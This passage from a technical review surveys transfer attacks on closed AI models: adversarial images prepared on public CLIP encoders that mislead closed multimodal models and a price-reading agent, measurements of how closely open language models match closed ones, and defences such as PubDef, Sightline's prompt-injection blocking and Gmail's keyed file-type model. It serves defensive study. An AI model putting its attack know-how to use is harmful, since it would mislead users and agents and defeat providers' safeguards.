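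Zhang and colleagues nevertheless misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 by applying a basic technique, about a decade old, to several public CLIP models at once. Their tasks may explain part of the difference, because making a model name the wrong person or prefer the wrong watch requires a narrower error than making it describe a different scene. Across six models, they measured success rates of 22–100% for attacks meant to make a model mistake one person for another or fail to recognise a forbidden picture. They report that attacks causing misperception transfer between models more reliably than image-based attempts to break a model's safety rules.

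In the latest figures, from October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 93% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying them beforehand. They found the regions of each picture that mattered most by covering parts of it and checking how an open-weight model's answers changed. Querying the closed model itself for this step raised the maximum to 97%. Both figures are maximums, so they do not show how much the queries usually help.

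*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports a small test in which OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1 was asked to reproduce altered and unaltered versions of 25 pictures. The alterations, which were too small for people to notice, had no detectable effect on the reproductions. The paper's explanation is that the generator replaces each part of a picture with an entry from a fixed list, so a slight change leads to the same entry, just as 3.2 and 3.4 both round to 3. Larger alterations might survive, and the result concerns a model that produces pictures, not one that answers questions about them.

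### Whether a provider's own encoder is safer

Qian and Kang carried out a small probe of how the choice of encoder affects their attack.

| Encoder in the target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP, which uses an improved version of CLIP's training | 52% |
| SigLIP, which trains on pictures and texts with a different loss | 45% |
| InternViT, the encoder of the InternVL models | 39% |

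Qian and Kang call this probe preliminary. It suggests that a different encoder helps protect against the attack, but it probably overstates how much. The 82% matches their result on an agent whose weights they had used to prepare the attack, so the CLIP row seems to apply to an outsider with an exact copy. If so, the outsider in the other rows both lacks an exact copy and faces a different family of encoder. A test on a second CLIP encoder with different weights would have separated these two effects.

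Yuan and colleagues' results on open-weight models suggest that a model's encoder family alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer to it. Their attack, which used three CLIP encoders as proxies, succeeded on 87.1% of pictures with GLM-4.6V, 69.0% with Kimi K2.5, 57.3% with a Llama 3.2 model and 28.0% with Gemma 3. Gemma 3 has a SigLIP encoder, and Alibaba started from the related SigLIP 2 for Qwen3-VL, yet the attack succeeded on about 80% of pictures with the two Qwen3-VL models. The 28% for Gemma 3 may overstate the attack's success, because the four older methods that failed almost everywhere else scored 9–16% on it. Its descriptions may have resembled the target's for reasons unrelated to the attack.

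Training an encoder privately prevents outsiders from downloading an exact copy, but the encoder may still behave like public ones, especially if the provider uses a similar design and similar pictures from the internet. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared ten encoders and found that they focused on quite different regions of the same picture, but their attack still reached high rates on closed models. OpenAI created CLIP, yet GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of the three companies' models in the table, so sharing a developer with a public encoder does not reliably predict a higher rate.

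In the calculation with averaged gradients, the ceiling of 71% falls as the part peculiar to the target gets longer, following the same formula as for a base model that has been trained further. The calculation does not depend on whether the encoder is secret, so to lower the ceiling a provider would have to make the encoder respond differently, for example through its design, data or the rounding that may have protected gpt-image-1. The provider would then have to measure whether attacks from a varied set of public encoders fail. Mamede and colleagues varied such factors one at a time for deepfake detectors, and a similar experiment on multimodal models would show which differences are worth introducing.

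A provider can also keep its encoder and check the agent's answer in another way. For the agent with the 82% attack success rate, compressing the screenshot lowered the rate only to 72%, while requiring a separate component to verify the price before the agent acted lowered it to 12%. The check also reduced accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. Qian and Kang warn that an attacker could then target the component that reads the price, if it also works from the image.

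Taking the price from the page's underlying text avoids that problem. In another preliminary comparison, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against agents that used both this text and a screenshot, and 13% of the time against agents that used only the text. The altered picture should not have affected the text-only agents, so the 13% probably includes ordinary mistakes or flaws in the test.

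## How closely open language models match closed ones

The studies of image attacks on closed models did not measure how similar the proxies were to their targets. Outsiders can measure this for language models if the provider's interface returns log-probabilities. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) did so for eleven models to learn when researchers who study the inside of an open model can draw conclusions about a closed one. Attackers who prepare inputs on a proxy rely on the same similarity. The team found that pairs of models agree more on answers than on which parts of the text matter, although much of the agreement on answers comes from both models being right.

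### Log-odds and two kinds of agreement

Suppose a model reads a passage and has to answer a question about it with "true" or "false". Its log-odds are

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

A positive value means "true" is more likely than "false", and a value of 5 means it is about 148 times as likely. The outsider needs only two log-probabilities to calculate the value.

Prediction fidelity is r², the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over many questions. It is 1 if one model's values lie on a straight line when plotted against the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here are invented log-odds for six questions.

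| Question | Correct answer | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | True | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | True | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | False | −3 | −5 |
| 5 | False | −4 | −2 |
| 6 | False | −5 | −5 |

Both models answer everything correctly, and r² is 0.85.

To find out which sentences matter, the outsider deletes one sentence from the passage, asks again and subtracts:

attribution = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

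Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' attributions over many sentences. Suppose question 3 asks whether a museum is free on Sundays, and the passage has three sentences.

| Deleted sentence | Open model's log-odds | Attribution | Closed model's log-odds | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | | 5 | |
| "Admission is free at weekends." | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| "The museum joined the free-Sunday scheme." | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
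| "It owns 40 paintings." | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two models give the same answer with the same confidence but rely on different sentences, and the r² between their attributions is almost 0. An outsider who studied only the open model would try changing the sentence about weekends, which would barely affect the closed model's output.

### Results for eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues tested four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. They deleted each sentence of each prompt in turn, including the instructions and the question, which gave 27,516 deletions per model. They repeated the comparison on WinoGrande, where a model fills a blank with one of two options; ANLI, where it judges whether one statement follows from another; and RACE, a reading test with four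 possible answers per question.

For pairs of one open and one closed model on BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 (range 0.097 to 0.845) and median attribution fidelity was 0.404 (range 0.031 to 0.555). The lowest prediction fidelity values came from the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which agreed poorly with every other model, including larger Qwens. Prediction fidelity generally exceeded attribution fidelity on the other benchmarks too.

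Half of those pairs included no model with secret weights, because three of the six models that Chlenski and colleagues treated as closed were large Llama models. Anyone can download these, but the team lacked the computing capacity to run them and could only use them through an interface. One of them, Llama 3.3-70B, had a prediction fidelity of 0.852 with GPT-4o, slightly above the top of the open-to-closed range, so an outsider with enough hardware has a better match than that range suggests.

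An attribution fidelity of 0.404 is well below what a perfect match would have scored. Random variation can explain very little of the gap, because GPT-4o's own attributions had a correlation of 0.953 between two runs. Their correlation with results collected about two months earlier was lower, at 0.891, partly because the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. Measurements on a closed model can therefore go out of date without any announcement.

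Part of the open-to-closed median r² of 0.404 comes from effects unrelated to understanding the passage. For instance, deleting the question lowers any model's confidence in its answer. Chlenski and colleagues estimated the size of these effects by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. Over all pairs, the shuffled attributions produced an r² of 0.175. When they counted only sentences from the passages, the shuffled value fell to 0.017, while the open-to-closed median fell only to 0.365. The 0.365 is therefore the better estimate of how similar the models' reasons are.

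The data also lack many of the closed models' most confident answers. The interfaces returned 19 log-probabilities, and when a model is nearly certain of "true", "false" may not be among them. The team left such cases out, which removed about a quarter of the deletions for pairs that include GPT-4.1.

The highest attribution fidelity of all 55 pairs, 0.826, was between two closely related versions, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B. Sharing only a family name helped less. The small Llama model had a median of 0.450 with the three large ones, compared with 0.393 for open-to-closed pairs from different families. This suggests that a shared base could matter a great deal for a product like Composer 2, but the two Llama versions are closer in purpose than a general model and a specialised coding model.

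### Agreement when the correct answer is fixed

In the invented table of six questions, the r² of 0.85 comes entirely from the difference between the true and the false questions. Within either group of three, the open model's confidence doesn't predict the closed model's, and r² is 0. Two models that are usually right will have high prediction fidelity even if they have nothing else in common.

Real models show a milder version of this. Prediction fidelity between Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 on all questions, but 0.42 on those whose correct answer is "true" and 0.35 on those whose correct answer is "false". The medians across all open-to-closed pairs follow the same pattern.

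| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", both models right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", both models right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Attribution fidelity hardly changes in the second and third rows, because an attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so a general leaning towards "true" or "false" cancels out. In the last two rows, attribution fidelity is the higher of the two measures. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows only as a diagnostic, since restricting the data to correct answers also narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself tends to lower r².

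The models largely agree on correct answers and moderately agree on reasons, but their confidence levels are less similar than the pooled figure suggests. The short summary of the finding, that models agree on the answer but often disagree on why, therefore needs some qualification.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy. Across the 55 pairs, its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94. By comparing answers alone, an outsider could probably pick the public model whose reasons are most similar to a closed model's, but wouldn't know how similar those reasons are.

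Models can also be compared by the mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that the overlap is larger for more accurate models. In HELM, a public collection of test results, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a relationship between the models. A provider therefore can't assume that the public model most similar to its own is one known to be related to it.

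### When an open model finds the right sentence

Results vary widely between questions, which the medians don't show. Chlenski and colleagues compared which passage sentence GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-14B, its best open stand-in, picked as most influential. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. The two models picked the same sentence 82% of the time in the top third and 47% of the time in the rest. In the top third, guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, so some of the agreement doesn't require a language model.

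Because the ranking uses only the open model, anyone with Qwen can predict, without querying GPT-4o, on which questions Qwen's choice of sentence is likely to be right for GPT-4o too. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a substitute, since the match was no better for any of the six targets on the questions where Qwen was most confident.

The method worked mainly for "true" answers, which usually rest on one stated fact. A "false" answer often rests on something the passage leaves out, which no deletion can reveal. The method also worked poorly on mistakes that Qwen didn't share. When a target was wrong, the two models picked the same sentence on 66–80% of the top-third questions if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but on 40–49% if Qwen was right, no better than on the other questions. This limits what an outsider can learn about a closed model's existing errors from a proxy that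 doesn't make them.

Agreement was also much lower for small changes to the text. When the team deleted single words instead of sentences, the median open-to-closed attribution fidelity fell from 0.404 to 0.130.

The models agreed even less in how they responded to changed instructions. In a test on 400 ANLI questions, the team replaced the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The r² between two models' shifts averaged 0.092 over all pairs. It was only 0.095 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though their prediction fidelity in this test was about 0.84. The team also tuned a system prompt for each model and gave it to the others, whose accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. Instructions that a provider adds to each request, as Cursor does, can therefore make a proxy less reliable.

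### Why similar attention predicted so little

Most language models use attention to move information between tokens. At each step, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information the heads take from each. The open models distributed attention over the prompt in nearly the same way. When Chlenski and colleagues averaged the weights over all heads and layers, the median r² between pairs of open models was 0.904, and even the smallest Qwen model fitted the pattern.

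Yet the open models' attention explained almost none of the variance in the closed models' attributions. The median r² was between 0.001 and 0.004, depending on how the team combined the attention heads.

One reason is that attention weights are never negative, while a sentence can push the answer towards "true" or "false", so two sentences can receive equal attention and have opposite effects. Attention was slightly better at predicting the size of an effect regardless of its direction, with an r² of 0.12–0.14 on passage sentences for the two simpler ways of combining heads.

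The mathematics of the last layer shows what is missing. Deleting a sentence changes the list of numbers from which the model calculates its scores. The effect on the answer is

attribution = (length of the change) × (length of v) × cos θ

where v is the direction that separates "true" from "false" in the last layer, and θ is the angle between the change and v. Suppose v has length 1 and a deletion causes a change of length 10 in two models. If the cosine is 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other, the attributions are +1 and −1. In the experiment, most cosines were close to 0, so small differences in angle could reverse an effect.

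The open models agreed well on the length of the change (median r² of 0.843) but poorly on the cosine (0.201). Much of the agreement on length came from instructions, because deleting one causes a large change in every model. For passage sentences alone, the median r² for length was 0.599. Attention may show that a model has taken in a sentence, but not which direction the sentence moves the answer.

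### An open model that traced other models' data

A second study from 2026, *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues), seems to contradict this, because it successfully used attention in one model to explain the outputs of another. *Sightline* studied programs that insert data, such as a customer's message or a web page, into a prompt template and then act on the model's output. For security, a developer needs to know which of those inputs reached the output, because the program should treat the output as untrusted if untrusted text did. Assuming that every input reaches the output is safe but wasteful, because 12–14% of the inputs did not in calls taken from 2,103 groups of public code repositories.

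Sightline runs a model on the full prompt and output and records each head's attention to each input at the positions where the model predicts the output. A simple statistical classifier, trained on annotated examples, then labels each input as used or unused in the output. Xu and colleagues needed the classifier because attention alone is misleading. They proved that a head can put nearly all of its attention on an input and pass on nothing from it.

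In a test that imitated closed models, each of four models read calls that another had answered. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising inputs that reached the output and one for recognising inputs that did not. Assuming that every input reaches the output would score about 47.

| Model that reads | Qwen's outputs | Granite's outputs | Gemma's outputs | Nemotron's outputs |
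|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 85.2 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

When one model read another's outputs, scores averaged 0.4 points lower than when the other model read its own, with differences ranging from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. The largest differences in both directions involve Nemotron, which has only four attention layers for Sightline to read. Among the other three models, the differences range from −2.2 to +1.3 points.

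All four are small open-weight models that Xu and colleagues treated as closed. The result is good evidence that the method transfers between small models of different families, but it does not show how well a small model would read the outputs of a much larger commercial one.

### How both results can be true

The two studies address different questions. Xu and colleagues count an input as used if the output visibly reflects it. Three commercial models assigned the reference labels by reading the prompt and the output, without access to the internals of the model that produced the output. Any sufficiently capable reader could therefore find the correct answer in the text. Chlenski and colleagues examine how a closed model would react to a prompt it has not yet seen, which depends on the closed model itself.

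When a closed model's summary of a contract mentions a penalty clause, researchers can use an open model to detect that the summary drew on the clause, even if the open model would have written a different summary. The open model is less reliable for predicting whether the closed model would still have mentioned the penalty if the clause had been worded differently.

Having the target model's output helps in other studies too. *AttriBoT* (2024) gave a small model a response written by a larger model of the same family and measured how deleting parts of the context changed the probability of that response. The small model's results correlated highly with the large model's. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on one model's internal values identified the important steps in another model's written reasoning as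 accurately as a classifier trained on the values of the model that wrote it. BoolQ answers are only "true" or "false", so they give another model far less information than a paragraph does.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) explains a closed model's output by using a smaller open model to calculate which words of the prompt made that output likely. The explanation can be useful, but it describes how the open model connects the prompt to the output, and the closed model may have connected them differently.

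The studies also used attention differently. Chlenski and colleagues combined all heads into one number per sentence, without fitting any parameters. Sightline keeps the heads separate and learns from labels which ones matter. Its score fell by 6.6 to 13.7 points when Xu and colleagues averaged the heads within each layer. Averaging may therefore partly explain why attention failed in the first study, although keeping the heads separate would not make up for a missing output.

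### What the measurements mean for attacks

Neither study prepared adversarial inputs on a proxy and tried them on a closed model. Xu and colleagues did test Sightline as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. With a rule that blocks risky actions based on untrusted text, Sightline blocked all 34 attack actions. But the agent and the reader were the same open model, and the attacks came from an existing benchmark and were not designed to evade Sightline.

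Preparing an attack resembles the harder of the two questions, because the outsider has to predict how the target will respond to a changed input. Attribution fidelity is therefore more relevant than agreement on answers, and an r² of 0.404 is less reassuring for a provider than it looks. The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.64, and its role is roughly that of the cosine between gradients in the 100-weight example. If the effects of sentences simply added up, an outsider who changed sentences in proportion to their effect on the proxy would achieve about 64% of what full access allows. In the 100-weight example, 50% was enough to flip the answer. For single words, the same calculation gives about 36%.

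These percentages do not measure how often attacks would succeed. Deleting a sentence is a much cruder change than the insertions and rewording that real attackers use. Attackers can also search for the few inputs that work, combine several proxies, or concentrate on questions where one sentence decides the answer. Attacks may therefore succeed even when the average likeness is low, as the high success rates of some image attacks on closed models suggest.

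The figures also describe older models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were no longer the strongest closed models in 2026, and Xu and colleagues already used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to label their data. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they found no log-probabilities for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models make more of the same mistakes as one another, so newer models could be closer to one another than these are, but the measurements cannot confirm this. The measurements also cover only short answers from a fixed list, whereas most products generate free text.

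A provider can measure more than an outsider because it has both its own model's weights and those of any public model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a model before release against at least one very similar proxy and at least one dissimilar one, selected by centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. This measure may be a poor guide to whether two models make their predictions for the same reasons. Among ten pairs of open models, Chlenski and colleagues found that it rose with prediction fidelity but fell as attribution fidelity rose.

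The provider could compare gradients instead. In digit-recognition experiments by Demontis and colleagues, the better a proxy's gradients aligned with the target's, the more closely the alterations prepared on it resembled those an attacker with full access to the target would have made. The comparison is fast because it does not require simulating an attack. It ranks proxies by how dangerous they are to one target but does not predict the damage, so the provider still has to try the attacks.

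## Training the closed component against public proxies

A provider can test its closed model against attacks built on public models, then train it to answer correctly the inputs it got wrong. In 2023, Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence called PubDef on this idea. In tests on image classifiers, PubDef withstood attacks from public models better than the usual method of robust training and lost much less accuracy on ordinary images. It does not cover attackers who train their own proxies, and a later study of Gmail's malware scanning shows how much this gap can matter.

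### Adversarial training and what it costs

The usual method is adversarial training. At each step, the provider alters a training image so that the model in its current state gets it as wrong as possible, within a limit on the size of the alteration. The provider then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

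max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where f_θ is the model, x the image, y the correct answer, L the loss and δ any alteration within the limit.

A model trained this way makes more mistakes on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Sitawarin and colleagues report 96.3% accuracy for an undefended model and 85.3% for the adversarially trained model they used for comparison, which makes about four times as many mistakes.

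*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports a smaller gap among public classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 68 undefended models averaged 75.8% and the 17 defended ones averaged 71.7%. But the two groups contain different model designs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the defence.

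Adversarial training probably lowers accuracy on ordinary images partly because the model has to be right about every alteration within the limit, including the many that no attacker would find with a proxy. The model may also have to stop using the fragile patterns described in the first section, which help on ordinary images. PubDef trains the model only on alterations that an attacker could prepare on a public model.

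### What PubDef assumes about the attacker

Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can download every public model for the same task and compute its gradients. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a model, either because they lack suitable data or because training would cost more than the attack would earn. They can submit one or more altered inputs, but not the long series of queries that some attacks require. This last assumption suits login systems and malware scanners, where a failed attempt can expose the attacker, and other products that limit queries.

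The closed model's weights also have to stay secret, because an attacker with full access to them can reduce a PubDef model's accuracy to 0%. PubDef therefore can't help a provider that runs a public model unchanged, as in the check-reading experiment. It also doesn't cover attackers like Pearce and Landers, who trained their own copy of Proofpoint's scorer.

### The game between attacker and defender

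Under these assumptions, each attacker strategy pairs one of *s* public models with one of *a* attack methods, so there are *s* × *a* strategies. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender wants accuracy on the altered images to be high and the attacker wants it low.

In a simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate model against each strategy and chooses which model to use. The numbers below are invented and cover two strategies.

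| | Images altered on public model A | Images altered on public model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trained against A | 95% | 45% |
| Defender trained against B | 45% | 95% |

If the defender always uses the model trained against A, the attacker prepares images on B and accuracy is 45%. If the defender chooses at random between the models trained against A and B for each image, accuracy is 70% whether the attacker uses A or B, because half of the images reach the model trained against the one the attacker used.

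Sitawarin and colleagues computed a table of this kind on CIFAR-10, with four public models, one attack method and four specialised defenders. When the attacker and the defender both chose optimally, accuracy was 73.0%.

PubDef then trains a single model against all four strategies at once. Its accuracy against them was 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. The lowest of these is still 17 points above the best mixture of specialists, because a model that has learned to withstand all four attacks does not depend on happening to match the one the attacker chose. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the best play in this larger game, where the defender can choose any weights, so PubDef relies on rules of thumb.

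### The training loss

PubDef looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ π_i × L(f_θ(x_i), y)

The first term is the loss on the original image, which keeps ordinary accuracy high. In the sum, x_i is the same image altered with strategy i, and π_i is the weight the defender gives to that strategy. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the loss is 0.2 on the original image and 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on four altered versions. With equal weights of 1/4, the total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The defender can also set the weights in proportion to the recent losses, so the most damaging attacks count more. The weights would then be about 0.42, 0.08, 0.17 and 0.33, and the total 0.97.

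Sitawarin and colleagues give two accuracy figures for ImageNet under the strongest attack because they trained one model with equal weights and another with loss-based weights. The equal-weight model classified 62.3% of images correctly, the figure in their text, and the loss-weighted model 63.0%, the figure in their main table. A version that needs less computation, picking one strategy at random at each step, reached only 58.6% on ImageNet but worked well on the two smaller datasets.

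The altered images depend on the public models and not on θ, so the defender can prepare them once, before training starts. Conventional adversarial training must make new ones at every step. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that the random version of PubDef takes 26 units of computing time for a typical run, compared with 50 for adversarial training. Preparing the images, which the defender can reuse for the next model, takes 16 of the 26 units.

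### Choosing a few public models

Training against every public model would take a lot of compute. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a public model was trained mattered more for the defence than its design. They sorted the models into four groups: ordinary models, those adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, those adversarially trained with a limit on the total change, and those trained to tolerate corruptions such as noise.

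The defender first picks the most robust model from each group trained for robustness, and any model from the group of ordinary models. The defender then trains PubDef against these models and attacks it from all the public models. If attacks from another model in the same group do more damage than those from the chosen one, the defender swaps that model in. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one swap each, and CIFAR-10 needed none. Training for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet used only three groups, because it was hard to find public models trained with a limit on the total size of the perturbation.

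On CIFAR-10, this rule gave 88.6% accuracy under the strongest attack. Training against four models chosen without regard to group averaged 62.9%, and training against one random model per group averaged 77.3%. Leaving out the corruption group lowered the rule's accuracy to 56.9%, while leaving out the ordinary models lowered it only to 83.4%. Training against 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point.

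### Results against 264 attacks

The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 attacks. Half of the models were ordinary and half were robust. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the strongest attack.

| Image collection | No defence | Best adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
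| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef was more accurate than adversarial training on all three datasets, both on ordinary images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same as that of an undefended model. On CIFAR-100, that accuracy was five percentage points lower than without a defence, and the model misclassified about half of the images under the strongest attack.

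Accuracy under attack is lowered partly by mistakes the model would have made anyway. The relative drop from ordinary accuracy gives a rough attack success rate on images the model would normally get right. This rate is 8% on CIFAR-10, 33% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet, compared with 19%, 52% and 43% for adversarial training.

In each test, the strongest attack is the single combination of public model and method that did the most damage across the whole collection of images. An attacker who submitted several versions of the same image would probably do better, as in Mamede and colleagues' deepfake tests, and the assumptions allow more than one attempt. Sitawarin and colleagues did test images prepared jointly on four public models. On CIFAR-10, these images left accuracy at 91.7%, doing less damage than images prepared on the best single model.

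The strongest attack on PubDef's ImageNet model came from a public model with the same architecture, ResNet-50. The shared architecture evidently still helped the attacker after the training.

PubDef was trained against only one of the 11 attack methods, on three or four of the public models. When the test included attacks not used in training, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 90.3% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10, from 52.6% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 70.6% to 63.0% on ImageNet. However, the test was not fully independent of the training, because the swaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet depended on attacks from the other public models.

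Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef copes with unfamiliar attacks because alterations from different proxies resemble one another. For three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 independent directions accounted for 90% of the variation among alterations prepared on adversarially trained models. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would suggest, because four models and 11 methods yield only 44 alterations per image, which can't vary in more than 44 directions. Alterations prepared on ordinary models had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04.

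Because gradient alignment is linked to transfer, a more direct defence might be to train the closed model so that its gradients differ from those of the public models. The team tried a version of this on CIFAR-10. It reached 86.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.9% under the strongest attack, both well below PubDef.

### Attackers who train their own proxies

Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker with a privately trained proxy may get past PubDef, but their main test did not include such an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines this case in a very widely used product.

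Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify an attachment's type and send it to a scanner specialised in that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the wrong scanner checks it. Gmail ran the same weights that Google had published, so outsiders had an exact proxy for this step. With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues confirmed that an altered malicious file could pass through the whole system, although they also had to get around other checks, including one based on the file's extension.

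They then looked for a private version of Magika that would withstand attackers who know its design, have similar data and can train as many proxies as their resources allow. Retraining the model from a different random start lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed ten bytes and had one proxy. As the attacker trained more proxies, the rate rose back towards the level possible with full access to the model.

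Nasr and colleagues also trained a private model on files altered to fool the public one, a method close to PubDef with a single public model. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they trained against changes of 15 bytes. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered succeeded almost every time. The team did not pursue the method, partly because attackers could train their own proxies in the same way.

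PubDef achieved robustness on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy, but that result did not carry over to this task. This may be because an attacker can replace a byte in a file with any other value, whereas attackers in the PubDef experiments could change each pixel only slightly. Nasr and colleagues also used only one public model, while Sitawarin and colleagues found that several kinds were necessary.

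The defence that Google adopted uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes before the private model reads them. It scrambles them in blocks of 16 with a simplified form of AES, a standard encryption method. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can train proxies only with other keys. In the test, an attacker with 512 such proxies had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

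How well PubDef works depends on how closely the public models in its training resemble the attacker's proxy. The key works as long as the attacker can't guess it, but it may suit few other tasks. Nasr and colleagues think it works for identifying file types because they differ so much that a model can still tell them apart after scrambling. They warn that accuracy could fall sharply on tasks with subtler patterns. Even with file types, extra rounds of encryption reduced accuracy considerably.

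### Weaknesses that robust models share

An attacker who expects a robust target can choose a robust proxy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, published in July 2026, examined whether defences of the same kind leave the same weak points by mapping the pixels where slight changes still affect each model's answer. The maps of adversarially trained classifiers overlapped, mostly on the object in the picture, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common. If robust training makes every model insensitive to the background, the remaining sensitive pixels will tend to be the same ones.

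The experiments allowed each colour value to change by at most 4 of 255 steps, a quarter of the common limit. Images made with a basic attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. When the proxy and target were both adversarially trained but had different designs, the average was 5.8%. With full access to the adversarially trained targets, the same attack succeeded on about 30% of images on average, roughly five times the rate achieved through an adversarially trained proxy.

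The overlap was much more serious for defences that blur, compress or partly regenerate an image to clean it before it reaches the classifier. An attack that ignored the cleaning step succeeded on an average of about 16% of images across eight such defences. An attack prepared through one public cleaning method succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2%, depending on the defence, with an average of 79.5%. The paper reports an average of 80.4% because it includes an undefended classifier. But the attacker had an exact copy of the classifier behind the cleaning step, so a provider with a secret classifier might fare better.

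Two studies from 2025 also compared ordinary and robust proxies on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues averaged results over nine attack methods with a limit of 4 steps. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used one method with a limit of 16. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Target | Fenaux and colleagues, ordinary proxy | Fenaux and colleagues, robust proxy | Awad and colleagues, ordinary proxy | Awad and colleagues, robust proxy |
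|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.6% | 67.6% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 70.0% | 67.4% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

In both studies, attacks made with robust proxies worked better on robust targets than attacks made with ordinary proxies. Against ordinary targets, robust proxies did worse than ordinary ones in the first study and better in the second. The larger alterations in the second study may explain this difference, because they can inflate the success rates of some proxies, as noted in the first section. If so, the drop to 13.2% overstates how many weaknesses the robust models share. The models may also make some of the remaining errors on unaltered images.

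With the small limit, matching a robust target with a robust proxy had a modest average effect on ImageNet and a larger one on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary proxy raised the error rate of robust targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a robust proxy raised it by 17.2 points. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier tests, which used only ordinary proxies, underestimated the danger by a factor of up to 3.7.

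PubDef partly addresses this problem by including robust models among the public models the defender trains against. An attacker could still train a model using the published PubDef method and the same public models, then use it as a proxy. Two models trained against the same attacks may share their remaining weaknesses, but no published test has checked this.

### Models released later

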